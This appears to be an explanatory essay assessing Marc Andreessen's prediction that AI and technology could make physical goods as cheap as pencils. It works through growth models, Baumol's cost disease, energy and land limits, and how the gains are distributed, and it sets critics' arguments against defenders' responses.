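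The result depends heavily on σ. With σ at 0.75, GDP would more than triple. The result also depends on how much work remains for people. If AI and machines did 95% of tasks with infinite productivity and people did the other 5%, GDP would rise about 3.6-fold with σ at 0.3. If machines eventually did everything, growth in the model would explode. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) likewise concludes that growth will accelerate only once the vast majority of bottlenecks are gone.

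How soon this could happen depends on the pace of automation. If automation continues at its historical pace, Jones and Tonetti project that growth will reach only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income in their model becomes infinite around 2060. Both dates are sensitive to their estimates of how quickly industries automated tasks in the past, which they made using ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate was half as high, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

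Some readers think Jones's growth scenarios are far too cautious. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because its author expects automation to come earlier. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to differences in how seriously they take bottlenecks.

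These models are mostly about GDP, but the pencil claim is about physical goods. Conversable Economist quotes Jones's remark that a desk computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. American income per person still grew at about 2% a year. A unit of computing became far cheaper than a pencil without transforming growth, and the same could happen to refrigerators, so slow growth is weak evidence against Andreessen. The bottlenecks that would refute him are in the production of the goods themselves, such as the hour of installation.

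### How wages can rise while prices fall

Andreessen writes that productivity growth raises wages and lowers prices. It can do both because the labour cost per unit is the wage divided by output per worker. If a worker earns $30 an hour and makes 10 chairs an hour, each chair costs $3 in labour. If better machines raise output to 100 chairs an hour and the wage doubles to $60, the labour cost per chair falls to 60 cents.

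At ordinary rates of progress, goods would take a very long time to become as cheap as pencils. A $1,000 refrigerator would have to fall in price by 99.95% to match a 50-cent pencil. If wages rise by 3% a year and output per worker by 5%, unit labour cost falls by 1.9% a year and takes nearly 400 years to fall that far. But working time may be a better measure than dollars, because a given price matters less to people with higher pay. At $25 an hour, someone has to work 40 hours to buy the refrigerator and 72 seconds to buy the pencil. With the same 5% growth in output per worker, the working time needed to make the refrigerator would fall by 99.95% in about 156 years. AI would have to raise productivity much faster than 5% a year for anyone now alive to see refrigerators become as cheap as pencils.

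Pay also rises in jobs where productivity does not. A nursery competes with chair factories for staff, so it must raise wages even if each carer still looks after the same number of children. Its labour cost per child therefore goes up. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

### The $100 television and the $1 million degree

In *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment*, published in March 2023, seven months before the manifesto, Andreessen divided the economy into two to explain why some things keep getting more expensive. Where regulation is light, he wrote, technology lowers prices and improves quality every year. In education, health care and housing, he argued, governments and established companies use licensing, price fixing and monopoly to keep new technology out. This was the reasoning behind his contrast between the $100 television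 and the $1 million degree. He claimed that AI would not cause mass unemployment because it was "already illegal for most of the economy".

In the *Fortune* article *Marc Andreessen*, Mollman (2023) recalls that Andreessen made a similar argument at a conference in 2017, when his "slow sector" also included childcare, care of the elderly and construction. Regulation plausibly explains some of these high prices, especially for housing in cities that restrict building. But Baumol's explanation fits childcare better, because looking after small children takes people's time regardless of regulation. Repealing rules would help where regulation keeps prices high, but childcare prices would fall only if machines could do the work and parents would accept them.

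Housing is a difficult case for the pencil claim. Andreessen wrote in March that regulation was driving up house prices, and in October that all physical goods, which include houses, could become as cheap as pencils. Both can be true only if governments also let people build.

He also predicted that the regulated sectors would eventually make up 99% of the economy. This need not be a disaster, since something similar would happen if the pencil claim came true. If goods cost almost nothing, nearly all spending would go on other things, even if those had not become more expensive. *Beware arguments from cost disease* (Coey, 2025) makes the related point that slow overall growth is compatible with large increases in living standards.

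A family's cost of living also depends on how fast other prices rise. Suppose a household spends $1,200 a month on goods and $2,800 on rent, childcare, insurance and other services. If all the goods became free, its monthly bill would fall by 30%, from $4,000 to $2,800. If the price of everything else then rose by 3% a year while the household's income stayed the same, the bill would be back to about $4,000 after 12 years.

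## How did critics and defenders treat the promised end state?

Most of the anger at the manifesto in October 2023 had little to do with prices. Critics objected to Andreessen's list of enemies, which includes sustainability, tech ethics and risk management, to his claim that people who slow down AI are guilty of "a form of murder", and to his approving use of the Italian fascist Filippo Tommaso Marinetti. Current Affairs' *‘Techno-Optimism’ is Not Something You Should Believe In* called the text "unhinged and manic", but that description doesn't show that his prediction about prices is wrong.

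Few critics discussed the pencil claim. Meyer quoted it in his *Fortune* column but didn't ask whether goods could become that cheap. Current Affairs listed eleven of Andreessen's beliefs and left out the one about pencils. The blog post *marc andreessen’s i have a demand speech* discussed the "Abundance" section only for its forecast of 50 billion people. Pethokoukis didn't mention pencils in his essay defending the manifesto. None of these four writers named Strauss or Read.

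### Is it a utopia?

Meyer wrote that he was "all for techno-optimism" and craved the abundance that Andreessen wanted. But he thought it implausible to deny that Andreessen's promise to drive "income levels and quality of life into the stratosphere" was utopian. He also found it implausible that techno-optimism was "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", because the course of a society's progress is a political matter. He wanted to keep risk management and tech ethics as ways of steering towards a similar destination.

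Andreessen answered this charge by saying that he hoped only to slouch towards utopia. Speaking to Pethokoukis, he contrasted this with a world where a single global government makes every decision wisely and kindly. He said change happens in small steps because a fallible person has to sit down and write the code or design the rocket. He also recalled that early in the twentieth century people had argued that so much technological progress was coming "that you could finally make communism work".

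Meyer was discussing the promised end state, while Andreessen was discussing how to reach it. As an end state, goods as cheap as pencils are less utopian than the claims around them. They don't require better people, and shops already sell pencils at that price. The promise about everyone's income and quality of life is more open to Meyer's criticism, because it depends on who receives the money as well as on what things cost.

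### Energy and the size of the planet

The physicist Tom Murphy wrote in *Our Ugly Magnificence* that he didn't get far into the manifesto before dismissing it as a "delusional toddler tantrum". Hearing of its 50 billion people and thousand-fold increases in energy confirmed his impression. He objected on moral rather than physical grounds, accusing Andreessen of "human supremacy", the belief that people are entitled to control the rest of nature. He blamed this belief for a thousand-fold rise in extinction rates.

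Murphy borrowed a thought experiment from the essayist Eileen Crist, in which people share the world's wealth fairly among themselves but continue to take over the habitats of other species. Crist compares this to a victorious Third Reich whose citizens treat one another as equals. On this view, making goods cheap and distributing them fairly would not be enough. The argument will persuade only readers who give other species great moral weight.

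The physical objection is that using far more energy would heat the Earth directly. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, nearly all of which ends up as heat, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use rose 1,000-fold, the extra heat would equal about a sixth of the absorbed sunlight. The Earth radiates heat to space like a body at 255 kelvin, and radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so that temperature would have to rise to about 255 × (7/6)^(1/4), or 265 kelvin. That is 10°C of warming, not counting the effects of melting ice or extra water vapour.

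Solar power would avoid most of this heating, since the sunlight would have warmed the planet anyway. But panels that turn a fifth of the light reaching them into electricity would have to cover roughly the entire surface of the Earth, including the oceans.

Andreessen's thousand-fold target is therefore not a sensible plan for this planet. This objection does not affect the pencil claim, which requires only that energy be cheap. By the same arithmetic, using ten times as much energy as today would add only about 0.1°C of direct heating.

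Land is another possible limit. According to the *i have a demand speech* post, 8.1 billion people now use a fifth of all land, so 75 billion people living the same way would need the land of 1.85 Earths. The same method gives about 1.2 Earths for Andreessen's 50 billion. Both figures assume that land use per person stays the same, but taller buildings and better crop yields would reduce it.

Murphy made a more practical objection in *Inexhaustible Flows?* (2024). Sunlight will not run out, but panels, wires, inverters and batteries contain mined materials, so he doubted that a system built from them is truly renewable. He pointed out that living things capture the sun's energy with very few minerals that don't come from air or water. Recycling and using poorer ores might answer this objection, and both become more practical as energy gets cheaper, but builders of the first cheap power stations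 will still have to buy materials at today's prices.

Defenders of abundant energy think it would ease such conflicts. An essay in Works in Progress argues for energy so plentiful that it is almost free, partly so that people can stop "fighting over a fixed pie". Bradley (2023), in *“The Techno-Optimist Manifesto” (Marc Andreessen in the energy debate)*, opened with the thousand-fold passage and welcomed Andreessen as a new critic of "climate alarmism" in the tradition of Julian Simon.

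Another objection is that Andreessen's enthusiasm for fission is dated. In the 1990s nuclear power was the obvious alternative to coal, but solar panels then became so cheap that by 2023 the world was adding about 400 gigawatts of them a year, almost the capacity of all its nuclear plants. This comparison overstates solar's output, because panels produce nothing at night and a gigawatt of them generates perhaps a fifth as much electricity in a year as a gigawatt of reactors. Solar is still a good example of technology lowering a price, and including it would have strengthened Andreessen's manifesto.

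Events since then have helped both sides a little. In May 2025 President Trump ordered faster licensing of reactors and set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050, which weakens the political obstacle Andreessen complained about. But reactors take years to build, so it is too early to tell whether looser rules will make them cheap. Solar installations grew well beyond their 2023 level, which supports Andreessen's general optimism about energy more than his choice of fission.

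### Does growth reach everyone?

Lucas Ropek of Gizmodo called the manifesto "a hodgepodge of bad libertarian economics", citing as an example Andreessen's statement that productivity growth is the main driver of economic growth, wage growth and new jobs. Pethokoukis replied in *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics* that this was "Econ 101". He cited Paul Krugman, a Nobel laureate who is not a libertarian, who wrote that productivity is "almost everything" in the long run. In Pethokoukis's account, technology raises productivity, which produces growth and higher incomes for everyone.

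He was right about the sentence Ropek chose. The weak point is the word "everyone", because growth raises average income but not necessarily everyone's income. Andreessen told Pethokoukis that pay rises with productivity, because an employer who pays a worker less than the worker adds to output will lose that worker to a rival. But this argument applies only to people whose labour employers want.

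Current Affairs gave the fullest version of the distribution objection. The world produces enough calories for everyone, yet 2.37 billion people lack adequate food. During the Covid pandemic, rich countries hoarded vaccines and refused to waive the patents that kept poorer countries from making their own. Between 2009 and 2019, people in the richest tenth of the world gained an average of $1,800 a year in income, compared with $5 for the poorest tenth.

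The food example is a weaker objection to the pencil claim than it seems, because it concerns the quantity of food, while Andreessen measures abundance by price. Having enough food doesn't guarantee that poor people can buy it, but if someone has $2 a day and food costs $3, cutting the price to one cent solves the problem. Vaccines are a better example, because another dose was cheap to make and patents still restricted who could produce it. By the magazine's figures, the richest tenth received 24% of the decade's total income gain and the poorest tenth received 0.07%. The other 76% or so went to the 80% of people in between, so growth reached most of the world, but very little of it went to the people who needed it most.

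Noah Smith, an economics writer, supported Andreessen with reservations in *Thoughts on techno-optimism*. He distinguished between believing that much is left to invent and believing that inventions will improve life, and said he believed both, on condition that governments choose the right policies. He defended several of Andreessen's "enemies", including competent bureaucracies and the research laboratories of monopolies, and wrote that society has to work out how to spread the benefits of technology widely.

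Sceptics answered that a pessimist could accept all of this, since a person who expects technology to help only under good policies might constantly warn about bad ones. They read Andreessen as believing instead that markets and technology will improve everyone's life as long as regulators and other critics don't interfere. Smith and these sceptics disagree mainly about the word "optimist", and both think that somebody has to make sure the gains spread.

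Andreessen's best reply is Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep only about 2% of the value they create. Most of the rest reaches customers as better or cheaper products without a government having to redistribute it, but only customers who can pay for those products benefit.

### "Everything you need and want for pennies"

On 25 January 2025, Andreessen wrote on X that a world where AI made human wages crash would "logically, necessarily" be one where productivity soars and the prices of all goods and services fall to "near zero". He called this a "consumer cornucopia". The prediction goes further than the pencil claim because it includes services.

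Landymore, in *Top AI Investor Says Goal Is to Crash Human Wages*, wrongly reported that Andreessen thought AI must crash everyone's wages before it could deliver utopia. Andreessen's "if wages crash, prices crash" doesn't imply that wages have to crash first, or that anyone should want them to. Landymore also took "logically, necessarily" to mean that the fall in wages was inevitable, but in Andreessen's post those words describe the step from falling wages to falling prices. The blog post *Penniless* (2025) more accurately reads Andreessen as thinking that the cost of human labour holds back a world of plenty, but still finds his post so out of touch that it makes people suspicious.

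The conditional isn't necessarily true either. Suppose a chair sells for $6, of which $3 pays a worker who earns $30 an hour and makes ten chairs an hour. The other $3 covers materials, land and profit. A robot that works at the same speed for $1 an hour would push the worker's wage down to $1 and the price of the chair down to $3.10. An hour's pay, which used to buy five chairs, would then buy about a third of one. For it to buy five again, the $3 for materials, land and profit would also have to fall to ten cents. Without that drop, the worker could afford far less than before, even though goods would be cheaper for anyone with an income from elsewhere.

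In the manifesto, Andreessen expects technology to raise wages. Fortune (2023) reported that in his June 2023 essay on AI he also promised lower prices and higher wages, and attacked the idea that there is only a fixed amount of work to do.

A standard model of production can give either result. In this model, output is K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital, such as machines and buildings, and L is labour, and the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. If AI systems that can do any human job multiply L by 1,000 while K stays the same, output rises 100-fold, but the wage, measured in goods, falls to a tenth of its old level. If capital also grows 1,000-fold, the wage returns to that level, and better technology can then push it higher. Andreessen's two statements can therefore both be true, but of different cases. In the case where wages crash, most of the goods go to the owners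 of capital.

### Cheap goods and people without pay

A person with no income can't buy a refrigerator, whether it costs $1,000 or 50 cents. Defenders of cheap abundance could reply that many people have savings, pensions or shares, which would buy far more if prices collapsed, but this wouldn't help people without any assets.

A better reply is that helping people whose wages crash would become very cheap. If the goods a person needs cost $20,000 a year today and their price fell by 99%, a government could provide them for $200 a year, funded by a small tax on the companies that own the machines. But Andreessen dislikes the most obvious way of doing this, a universal basic income, which is a regular payment to everybody. As Landymore noted, he wrote in the manifesto that it would turn people into "zoo animals". He would need to accept some other form of support or show that wages will not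 crash.

Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who shares Andreessen's optimism, agreed with Elon Musk that money might not matter in 2036, but "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*).

Another worry is that the owners of the machines might be powerful enough to block such a tax. Andreessen has answered fears about concentrated power by saying that AI empowers the many people who adopt it. *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* objects that widespread adoption is how AI companies would gain that power. The insult in the title is unhelpful, but the objection is sound, because a product can be useful to its customers and also make them dependent on its seller.

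### What has Andreessen said in 2026?

Andreessen's main reply is still that wages will not crash. In a January interview with Lenny's Newsletter, he called the panic about AI and jobs "totally off base". His partner David George published an essay in May that dismissed the "AI job apocalypse" as a "complete fantasy", according to Fortune (2026). In June, Andreessen argued in *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026) that AI would expand what people can do rather than replace them. These statements support reading the January 2025 post as a thought experiment about a future he doesn't expect.

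Andreessen has continued to stress how fast the cost of intelligence is collapsing, including in a16z's *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook*. But there he also explained why AI companies were increasingly charging by use, which is hard to reconcile with "too cheap to meter". He has also put more weight on obstacles. In *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), he blamed regulation, policy choices and infrastructure constraints more than technology for holding progress back. That helps explain why prices haven't collapsed, but it also makes his optimism harder to test, because he can blame any delay on governments.

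By autumn, critics were comparing Andreessen's promises with actual prices. Neely (2026), in *AI was sold as a deflation machine*, summarised an argument by the journalist Derek Thompson that Americans had expected mass unemployment in exchange for nearly free goods. Instead, almost everybody still had a job and prices were rising, partly because of spending on data centres. This is a fair complaint about how AI was sold, but it doesn't refute the January 2025 post, which made cheap goods conditional on a crash in wages that hasn't happened.

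Krugman (2026), in *One More Reason Americans Hate AI*, argued that hardly any of the benefits were reaching ordinary Americans. He noted that about two-thirds of the cost of a large AI campus goes on computing equipment, most of it imported, and that employment in the category that includes data centres had fallen since November 2022. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, replied that construction employment had risen over the same period, especially in the trades that data centres need, and that construction workers' real wages had risen too. Smith is more convincing about builders, though he admits that nobody knows how AI will affect income distribution in the long run. The electricians who wire data centres are also being paid for scarce human work, which would have to become cheap or unnecessary before everything cost pennies.
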